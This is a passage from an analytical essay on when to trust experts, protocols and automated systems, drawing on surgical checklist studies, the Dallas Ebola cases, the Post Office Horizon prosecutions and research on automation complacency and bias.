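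Mansharamani can reasonably reply that asking an expert questions is different from replacing the expert. In his essay for the Social Impact Review, he advises readers to find out what assumptions lie behind a recommendation and to add their own circumstances to the expert's general knowledge. The patient with the penicillin reaction does this, improving the doctor's answer while leaving the medical judgement to the doctor. Even Hardwig, who thinks patients should not read up on an illness and diagnose themselves, allows laypeople to raise objections as long as the expert decides whether they are sound.

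Clients can also accept everything an expert believes and still decline the advice. A patient may trust the surgeon's estimate that an operation has an 80% chance of curing their knee pain, but would rather live with the pain than have the operation.

Mansharamani wants clients to combine experts' opinions as well as question them, like an artist making a mosaic from tiles the experts provide. But combining the opinions may be the hardest part of the problem. In his statin example, someone has to decide whether the benefit to the heart outweighs the rise in blood sugar, which takes medical training as well as data. A patient who decides this alone has replaced the experts, and would do better to ask one of the doctors to weigh the two effects together.

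## How protocols and official presumptions help and how they fail

Doctors often base their advice on a protocol, a written procedure that fixes in advance what to do in a typical case. A nurse with a rule to isolate anyone whose temperature reaches 100.4°F (38°C) does not have to weigh the risk for each patient. The people who wrote the rule have already weighed it, with more time and better data than a nurse has during a night shift.

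Protocols also remind tired or interrupted staff of steps they might forget. Patients with the same symptoms should get the same treatment whoever is on duty, and an inspector can later check what staff did against the protocol.

The people who write a protocol can allow only for facts they foresee. If they assume that protective clothing works, their rule will be wrong when the clothing fails, and a nurse who follows the rule perfectly will repeat their mistake.

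### What surgical checklists achieve

The World Health Organization launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Operating teams go through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and that no sponge is missing. According to *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization*, the aim is to help teams recall crucial information and to improve communication, which breaks down in up to 30% of exchanges in operating rooms.

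In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published the best-known evidence, a study of eight hospitals in eight cities. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* reports these as relative reductions of 47% and 36%.

The study had no control group, so any other improvement in the hospitals over those months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

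In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found much less benefit in Ontario. They compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a relative drop of about 8.5% that could have been due to chance, and complications barely changed. The margin of error includes a fall in deaths of up to about 20%, far short of 47%. Their study was the largest of the 13 in a 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

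One explanation is that Ontario's patients were safer to begin with. In the eight-hospital study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in richer countries, though the smaller fall could have been due to chance. A checklist can prevent only the deaths caused by missed steps, and well-equipped hospitals may have fewer such deaths.

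Another explanation is ritual completion, in which staff tick the boxes without making the checks. Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and nearly all reported very high rates. In an editorial published with the study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really been using it. In 2012, Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed complete compliance, and saw teams skip many of the items.

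Defenders of checklists can also use ritual completion to explain away any disappointing result. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing patients whose teams completed the list with those whose teams did not, but teams are most likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger. A link between full completion and survival may therefore partly reflect how ill the patients were.

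In a randomised trial in Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues had surgical departments in two hospitals adopt the checklist in random order, which helps to separate its effect from general improvement. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Other results vary widely. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3%. Another review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results across 25 studies. In one American study it covers, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though the rise could have been due to chance. When researchers test many outcomes, some will improve by chance. The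 2024 review adds little certainty, because none of its 13 studies was randomised.

Checklists probably reduce complications when teams carry out the checks, but the eight-hospital figures are a poor guide to what a well-run hospital should expect. Even a small benefit may be worth having, since the checklist takes a few minutes per operation. If the fall in deaths in Ontario was real, the checklist prevented about one death in every 1,700 operations.

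### Two different mistakes in Dallas

On 25 September 2014, Thomas Eric Duncan went to the emergency department of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas with a fever. A few days earlier, he had flown in from Liberia, where Ebola was spreading. A nurse recorded that he had come from Africa, and his temperature reached 103°F during the visit, but staff sent him home with antibiotics. He returned by ambulance three days later and died on 8 October. The hospital first blamed its electronic records for hiding his travel history from doctors, then withdrew that explanation and said the doctors could have seen the history.

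Mansharamani uses this case to warn about relying on protocols, but it doesn't fit the warning very well. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already advised hospitals to ask feverish patients about travel. Staff asked but didn't act on the answer, so the patient would have been better off if staff had followed the protocol fully.

The second mistake is a better example of over-reliance. Amber Vinson, a nurse who had treated Duncan, flew to Cleveland on 10 October. Before her return flight on 13 October, she told the CDC that her temperature was 99.5°F. Fortune's *U.S. Ebola nurse flew despite reporting fever to CDC* (2014) reports that the agency let her board because its danger threshold was 100.4°F. The flight carried 132 other people, and Vinson tested positive for Ebola soon afterwards.

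Accounts differ on how firmly the CDC approved the trip. A spokesman quoted in WSVN's *CDC says 2nd nurse with Ebola was cleared to fly* says the official monitoring Vinson told her she could board. An official quoted in Keneally's (2014) *Second Ebola Nurse Told CDC About Slightly Elevated Temperature Before Flight* says only that nobody told her she couldn't.

The guidance did take exposure into account. According to NBC News' *Ebola Nurse Amber Vinson Checked with CDC Before Flight*, the CDC had put Vinson in a lower-risk category because it believed she had worn all the necessary protective equipment. The staff member who took her call looked up that category on the agency's website and found that people in it could fly if their temperature was below 100.4°F.

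But by then there was strong reason to doubt the category. Nina Pham, another nurse who had worn protective equipment while treating Duncan, had tested positive the day before the flight. Either the equipment or the way staff used it had failed, and the same could have happened to Vinson. CIDRAP's *Second Ebola-infected Dallas nurse triggers air passenger tracing* reports that the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, later said she should not have been allowed on the plane.

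### How likely does an infection have to be?

A simple calculation shows why the thermometer reading should not have settled the matter. Let p be the probability that a person is infected, C the cost of isolating someone who turns out to be healthy, and L the loss from failing to isolate someone who is infected. Isolating everyone with the same probability wastes C on the healthy ones, an average cost of (1 − p) × C per person. Isolating nobody costs p × L on average. Isolation is the better choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which means when

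p > C ÷ (C + L)

In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If missing a case of Ebola is 500 times as bad as isolating a healthy person, then under this rule doctors should isolate a patient when the probability of Ebola is above 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%.

National Geographic (2014) reports that about 50 health workers had been involved in Duncan's care or might have touched his bodily fluids. One of them was already known to be ill, which suggests a risk of roughly 2% per worker, ten times the threshold. One case is weak evidence, and some of the 50 had much closer contact than others. But at a risk of 2%, isolation is worthwhile if a missed case is more than 49 times as bad as a needless isolation.

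The temperature adds to this estimate but can't replace it. Suppose a reading of 99.5°F is twice as likely in someone with early Ebola as in a healthy person. It would raise the nurse's risk from 2% to about 4%, which is high enough that the nurse should stay off the plane. For a traveller with no known exposure, the same reading would raise the risk from one in ten million to only two in ten million, which is no reason to stay off the plane.

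The CDC could object that people with Ebola are not contagious until they have symptoms, so an infected nurse without a fever might harm nobody by flying. This is a good reason to choose a smaller L for a short flight than for a week at home with a family. But a rising temperature may be the first symptom, and nobody could be sure how Vinson would feel when she landed.

Isolation also has drawbacks. Confining 50 workers for the three weeks in which symptoms can appear would have left the hospital short of staff and might have discouraged others from treating Ebola patients. Keeping them off commercial flights is much less disruptive, and Frieden said that people under monitoring could still travel in private vehicles. Because C is lower for this restriction, the threshold for action is lower.

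Changing the fever threshold would not have solved the problem. The CDC had recently lowered it, although the Los Angeles Times' *CDC lowers temperature threshold for Ebola fever* (2014) reported that a public page still gave 101.5°F. A threshold low enough to stop Vinson would also have stopped many healthy travellers. Later that month the CDC revised its guidance to class health workers as higher risk if a colleague had caught Ebola without a known lapse in precautions. Nobody on Vinson's flight became ill, but one good outcome is weak evidence about whether a decision with a small chance of doing great harm was sound.

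### When the law trusts the computer

CDC staff could have departed from their guidance, but English law presumes that computers work correctly, and defendants have to overcome that presumption in court.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to cover any shortfall that appeared in their accounts. Faults in Horizon could create shortfalls when no money was missing, and the Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

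Harris (2025) explains in *The use of computer evidence in court* that, until 2000, courts could admit computer evidence only if it was shown that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since relied on a common law presumption, which comes from judges' decisions rather than a statute. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

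A defendant can therefore defeat the presumption with evidence of a fault, but that evidence is difficult to get. A sub-postmaster could see that the figures were wrong but not why, because the error reports and technical records belonged to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, which had built the system. Researchers at PROBabLE Futures (2025), a project on AI in criminal justice, argue that the presumption shifts the burden onto defendants. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for Horizon data before her trial in 2010, but the court would not order the disclosure her lawyers wanted. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

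In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including hers. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a definite loss, and had acted as though the accused had to prove otherwise.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* refers to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of sub-postmasters. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of cases at more than 900. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The benefits department also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported that the department's review of those cases was behind schedule.

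A reliable computer can still lead to a lot of false accusations. If 12,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000, there will be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 14, half of the shortfalls are false, even though the software gets 99.99% of accounts right. A court therefore needs to know how often the computer is at fault when it shows a shortfall, not just whether it usually works.

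According to DIGIT, the government blames the scandal mainly on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not on the presumption, and says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. There is some truth in this, because even without the presumption a dishonest witness could have sworn that Horizon was working.

The old requirement was sometimes little more than a formality. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working properly. But if prosecutors had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, someone would have had to state in evidence that it was, and defence lawyers could have questioned that claim and asked for the records behind it. Under the presumption, prosecutors did not have to address reliability unless the defendant first found a reason to doubt it.

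### Reform in 2026

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026) would have restored the requirement that Parliament had repealed. In March she replaced it with a more flexible version, under which courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

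The main argument for keeping the presumption is that nearly every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so requiring proof each time would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied, in a speech published on Parallel Parliament, that the more widespread such evidence becomes, the less sense it makes to exempt it from scrutiny. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, cited a letter from the minister saying that in France digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that in Germany systems must pass formal tests. He said that neither country's criminal courts had ground to a halt. These brief descriptions don't show how strictly courts apply the requirements, but they suggest that a stricter rule is workable.

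Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to act through the rules of court procedure, and the bill became law without it. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes*, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. It approved a draft rule for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

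The draft may change less than the campaigners wanted. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes it as a way to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so it would probably leave the presumption in place. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not include the draft.

Efforts to hold people responsible have also been slow. In October, Rose (2026) reported in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that the board advising on compensation was worried that regulators might lack the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

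### Allowing exceptions without making them arbitrary

Telling people to use their judgement is not enough to prevent such failures, because they will also overrule rules that are right. Staff who overrule a good rule on a hunch will probably add more mistakes than they remove, like the sceptic whose adviser was right in 90 cases of 100. A specific fact that the rule's writers didn't know is a much better reason. For example, if a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, learning that he has broken his leg is a good reason to disregard the prediction.

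When one mistake is far worse than the other, a protocol can make exceptions easier in the safer direction. Suppose 1% of the people a rule would release have a dangerous infection, and releasing an infected person is 500 times as bad as isolating a healthy one. Isolating the whole group would then be better than releasing it. In that situation, any member of staff should be free to add a precaution, but removing one should require a second opinion.

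Staff also need to know the assumptions behind a rule. If the CDC had stated in its guidance that the lower-risk category depended on protective equipment working, Pham's diagnosis would have been an obvious reason to stop using that category. The person answering the phone would still have needed to call someone senior with the authority to decide before the plane left.

The hardest question about computer evidence is how much a defendant should have to show before the prosecution must prove that the system works. If a bare denial is enough, defendants can use it to delay any trial, but if they have to identify the fault, they will often fail for the same reason as the sub-postmasters. A sensible middle course is to require a specific reason for doubt, such as repeated unexplained shortfalls, and then make whoever holds the records produce them. PROBabLE Futures recommends more scrutiny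 for more complex systems, so courts could accept a simple time stamp more readily than the output of a national accounting network.

People who depart from a protocol should write down their reason, and someone else should check how those cases turned out. The reviewer should also check a sample of cases in which staff followed the protocol, to find exceptions they should have made. Similar cases should get similar exceptions. If the same good reason keeps coming up, the people who maintain the protocol should add it.

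## Why people stop checking a reliable machine

Investigators at the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as correct from the start. Most people come to trust a machine gradually, after checking its output many times and finding nothing wrong. Psychologists first studied this process in aviation, where computers were taking over much of the flying and leaving pilots to supervise them.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. A pilot who ignores the fuel gauge for hours because a computer is tracking the fuel may be complacent. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, as when a pilot shuts down an engine because a screen reports a fire, without checking for other signs of fire. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate phenomena, and *Exploring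 automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity.

Both can lead to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't warn them. For example, a pilot may not notice that the plane has drifted off its altitude because no alarm sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift. Automation bias can also lead to commission errors, in which someone acts on the machine's wrong advice, like a driver who follows a satnav the wrong way down a one-way street.

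### The first experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator in half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to deal with any faults the system missed.

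For some participants the system caught a constant share of faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For others it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant rate were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. On average they caught 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for the others. When people had only the gauges to watch, they did very well however reliable the system was.

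Some of the people with a constant system had one that missed nearly half the faults, so a good record can't be the only cause of complacency. People may have no reason to look again at a machine that always behaves the same way.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured omission and commission errors in an experiment published in 1999. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another 6. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments never were.

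Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

Yet people did better overall with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, and its mistakes took away about 6. If all errors were equally harmful, the aid was worth having. It would have done more harm than good if each error it caused was more than about 1.8 times as bad as each error it prevented. That could easily be true in a real cockpit, where missing an emergency is much worse than forgetting a routine radio call.

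The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the map and the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

### What professional pilots did

The studies of professional pilots are more informative than those of students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation in which 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

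In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits missed about half of the automation failures in simulated flights. Every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down. There had been no other sign of fire, but about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one.

These false memories make accidents harder to investigate, because a pilot may sincerely report having checked the other instruments. They also suggest that some pilots thought they had confirmed the warning when they had only expected to.

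Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it may show only that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more.

### How attention drifts away

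Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed these findings in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They explain both complacency and bias mainly by where people direct their attention.

People check a new machine often at first. The checks find nothing, while other tasks need attention and bring immediate results. A pilot who looks back at the steering can correct an error at once, but one who looks at the automated gauges usually finds nothing wrong. So people shift their attention to the other tasks and check the machine less. Because it nearly always works, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that fewer checks were enough. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), writing about healthcare, describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness".

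Experience is a poor guide to whether a reliable machine needs checking, because people who check it and people who don't usually get the same results. If a machine makes one error in every 1,000 cases, about nine in ten people who leave 100 cases unchecked will come to no harm and will conclude that not checking was safe.

Noticing a failure interrupts this process. Romeo and Conti report that failures, especially the first, can greatly reduce trust in a machine. This may be why people in the 1993 experiment stayed alert when the system's reliability kept changing.

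Attention can also lapse while a person is looking straight at the evidence, which researchers call inattentional blindness. A driver may glance in the mirror before changing lanes and fail to notice the motorcycle in it. In 1997, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at them, and participants still missed the system's failures. A record that someone opened the right page or faced the right display is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

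### Why practice and training help so little

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not overcome it. Their account suggests this is because people practising with a reliable machine almost never meet a case in which checking was necessary. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to make omission errors.

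People may also not realise that a machine has misled them. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall. Nearly half of the errors the clinicians made while using it were linked to its misleading advice, yet all those interviewed denied that it had misled them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person or better instructions would help. They repeated their flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some participants learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

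The second person made no difference. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have distracted them, but real co-pilots have other work too. The "Verify" prompt didn't help either. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but had no effect on omission errors.

The attentional account can explain the difference. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, which can remind them of a warning about bad instructions at the right moment. When the aid gives no alert, nothing reminds them to look. Cutting commission errors by a third is a useful gain, although Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias if "prevent" means eliminate.

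### Output that is hard to verify

*Automation bias*, by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), was the largest early survey of the evidence outside aviation. They reviewed 74 studies from several fields, focusing on healthcare. Most showed that computer advice improved decisions overall. But in the studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice did (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). They also found that people relied on the computer more when they were inexperienced, unsure of themselves, inclined to trust it or under a heavy workload.

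Heavy workload often means doing several things at once, as in the cockpit experiments. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera noted that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as reading a scan. They argued that the bias depends on how hard it is to verify the machine's output. According to Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera expected people to trust a machine too much more often as verification became more complex.

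This helps reconcile their conclusion with the 1993 experiment, in which people with nothing else to do monitored the gauges very well. It takes a second to see that a needle has entered a red zone, but confirming that two drugs interact dangerously may mean finding a reference work, reading the entry and comparing it with the patient's notes.

Lyell and colleagues studied electronic prescribing in an experiment with 120 final-year medical students (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017). The software reduced prescribing errors considerably when its alerts were right. When they were wrong, Jovchevski and colleagues report, omission errors rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler prescribing tasks, compared with having no software.

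Harder tasks and interruptions didn't make the bias noticeably worse, which is hard to explain if the bias comes from mental load. Perhaps the differences in difficulty and interruption were too small, or perhaps looking up a drug was enough trouble to deter students even in the simple tasks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also cites research in which people had opened enough information to see that the software was wrong but followed it anyway, so making verification easier would not remove every error.

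Making the software more accurate also makes people less likely to catch the errors that remain. Fewer errors may still get through overall. If a machine's errors drop from 10 in 1,000 cases to 1, while the share that people catch drops from 80% to 20%, the number that get through falls from 2 to 0.8. But if the errors drop only to 5, with the same fall in the share caught, the number that get through doubles from 2 to 4.

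### Reading mammograms with a computer

Breast screening shows these effects in specialists at their normal work. A radiologist or other trained reader examines an X-ray of the breast and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer. Its designers meant the marks only as reminders to look, and readers were not supposed to cancel a recall because the software had marked nothing.

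Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-analysed a study in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. The original study found no significant effect on average. When the researchers separated readers by skill and cancers by difficulty, they found that the software helped the 44 less skilled readers detect 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but caused the 6 most skilled readers to detect 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hardest.

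The drop is large but uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers also chose the boundaries between groups after seeing the data, so the result needs confirmation with new readers.

An experiment by the same team supports the idea that the software does harm when it fails to mark a cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who saw the software's output with 19 who didn't, using the same 60 cases. For cancers that the software had left unmarked, readers with the software made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong, so these figures don't show how readers perform in ordinary practice.

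Complacency does not seem to explain all of these errors. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) found them even among readers who said they distrusted the software. They suggest several other causes. Dismissing the software's many false marks takes time that readers could have spent searching. Readers may also dismiss a correct mark when it appears among several obviously false ones.

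Readers may also become less cautious about borderline cases because they expect the software to mark anything serious. This can be sensible. Suppose a reader thinks a faint shadow has a 4% chance of being cancer. If the software marks 90% of cancers but also 40% of harmless shadows, the lack of a mark lowers the chance to about 0.7%, which may be too low to justify a recall.

But suppose the software is poor at detecting cancers that look like this shadow, and marks only 30% of them. Then the lack of a mark barely changes the chance of cancer, which stays at around 4% to 5%. A reader who relies on the software's average performance will wrongly dismiss the shadow. Such a mistake would harm the performance of the most skilled readers most, because they would have recognised these cancers on their own, while less skilled readers would often have missed them anyway.

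In another mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

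These drops overstate the harm from bad advice because they compare it with good advice, not with no advice. The results probably differ from the earlier study's because the systems made different types of error. Dratsch's system gave wrong answers, which readers who were less sure of their own answers had more reason to accept. The older software did the most harm by leaving difficult cancers unmarked, which mainly affected readers who could have found them unaided.

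### When a check is worth its cost

Whether someone is checking too little depends on how much checking would be right. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong in a particular case, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if nobody catches it and c the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks drug doses calculated by a computer. The computer gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error does £5,000 of harm on average, and each check costs £2 of the pharmacist's time. A check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £4, so it is worth making. If better software reduces the error rate to one in 10,000, the same check saves only 40p, which is less than it costs.

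The pharmacist should still check the most dangerous drugs. If an error with one of these causes £100,000 of harm, a check is worth £8 even with the better software. A pharmacist who stopped checking the other drugs might look complacent to an inspector, but would be using the time well.

The quality of the check matters as much as the machine's error rate. If tiredness reduces the share of errors that the pharmacist catches from 80% to 20%, a check with the original software saves only £1, which is less than it costs. Skipping the check would then be reasonable, but making it easier or giving it to someone less tired might be better.

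Checking also lets people detect changes in p, a benefit the formula leaves out. A pharmacist who never checks won't find out that a software update has made errors more common. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the effort outweighs the likely benefit in that case.

People may also leave out part of L when they decide whether to check. The pharmacist spends the time checking, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong dose. Someone who considers only the effects on themselves will check too little, even if they judge the machine's reliability perfectly.

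### How rare is too rare?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that most studies of complacency had not shown that people were complacent. People who have several things to watch must look away from each some of the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss a fault that appears and disappears between looks. People are complacent only if they check less often than the best possible rate, which researchers had seldom worked out.

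A calculation shows what they would have needed to know. Suppose a machine fails without warning once in 1,000 hours on average, each hour before someone notices costs £200, and a check costs £1 and always reveals a failure. If someone checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

1 ÷ T + (1 ÷ 1,000) × 200 × T ÷ 2

The first part is the cost of checking and the second is the expected loss from failures. The total is lowest when T is about 3.2 hours. Checking every 10 hours is therefore complacent, though someone who checks every 3 hours can still be unlucky and miss a failure for most of that time. If the machine becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval grows only tenfold, to about 32 hours, so people who reduce their checks in proportion to its failures will check far too rarely.

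The objection only partly undermines the 1993 experiment. People whose system varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed while doing the same other tasks, so people whose system had constant reliability could probably have caught far more than the 33% they did. But a system that varies in reliability may deserve more attention, and nobody calculated how much attention was best in either case.

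Later researchers measured checking directly instead of inferring it from missed faults. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey asked people to supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers identified the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded how many of them each person looked at. People who had seen the aid make mistakes during training looked at more of the necessary readings than people who had only been told it could be wrong, but still skipped some.

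This method is a big improvement because it can identify people who don't check, even when they happen to encounter no errors. However, it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because it treats checking everything as the ideal. If the aid is reliable and the checks are slow, skipping some readings could be the best policy.

### Ignoring the evidence or overruling it

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult evidence against the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they see that evidence but follow the machine anyway.

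They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence when the stakes are high, because the person should have looked. But they apply the term only if someone in that role could reasonably have found the evidence and recognised what it meant. A nurse with an impossible workload who skips a check is not showing automation bias in their sense, and the managers who set the workload deserve more of the blame. The time and effort a check takes should count as well, since skipping a check that wasn't worth making isn't negligent.

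Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong bias for a different reason. They argue that a person who has seen good evidence against the machine and still defers to it gives up some autonomy and fails in the duty to use human judgement when the stakes are high. They accept that deference can be rational when a machine clearly outperforms people at something people can't verify.

Rational deference is hard to tell from bias in practice. In the pathology experiment on time pressure, specialists replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases. Switching improved the answer in 29 cases and worsened it in 38, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But the specialists didn't know when they switched whether it would improve the answer, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

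A reviewer of their paper raised a related objection, that people who are unsure of their own judgement may be right to follow the machine. They reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the machine's performance justifies, however unsure the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data included too few people with irregular incomes, but follows the rating because the system is usually right.

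The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. The pathologists had only their own estimate, which might have been wrong. This suggests it is fairer to blame people only when contrary evidence gave them good reason to think the machine was wrong this time, rather than whenever they saw such evidence.

Better evidence that people defer to AI because it is AI comes from a 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants saw how a partner had behaved before, then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert.

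Some people follow a machine they don't trust because going against it is risky for them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour reliably, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. They also describe American doctors who risk being flagged as overprescribers, and even losing their licences, if they go against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. Training these doctors to check the score more carefully would do little good, because they may already know when it is wrong.

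## How people rely on AI assistants and agents

The machines in those studies did narrow jobs, such as reporting engine faults or marking suspicious areas on a mammogram, so a regular user could learn what they were good at. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers almost any question, and someone who has found it reliable on recipes has learned little about how reliable it is on tax law. Unlike a cockpit warning light, it also gives reasons for its answers. A fluent explanation can persuade people, and those who want to check it often ask the same assistant for more detail.

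AI agents carry out whole tasks, such as analysing a dataset. They make many small choices along the way, and a person who reads only the result may not realise there was anything to decide.

### Adopting an answer instead of working one out

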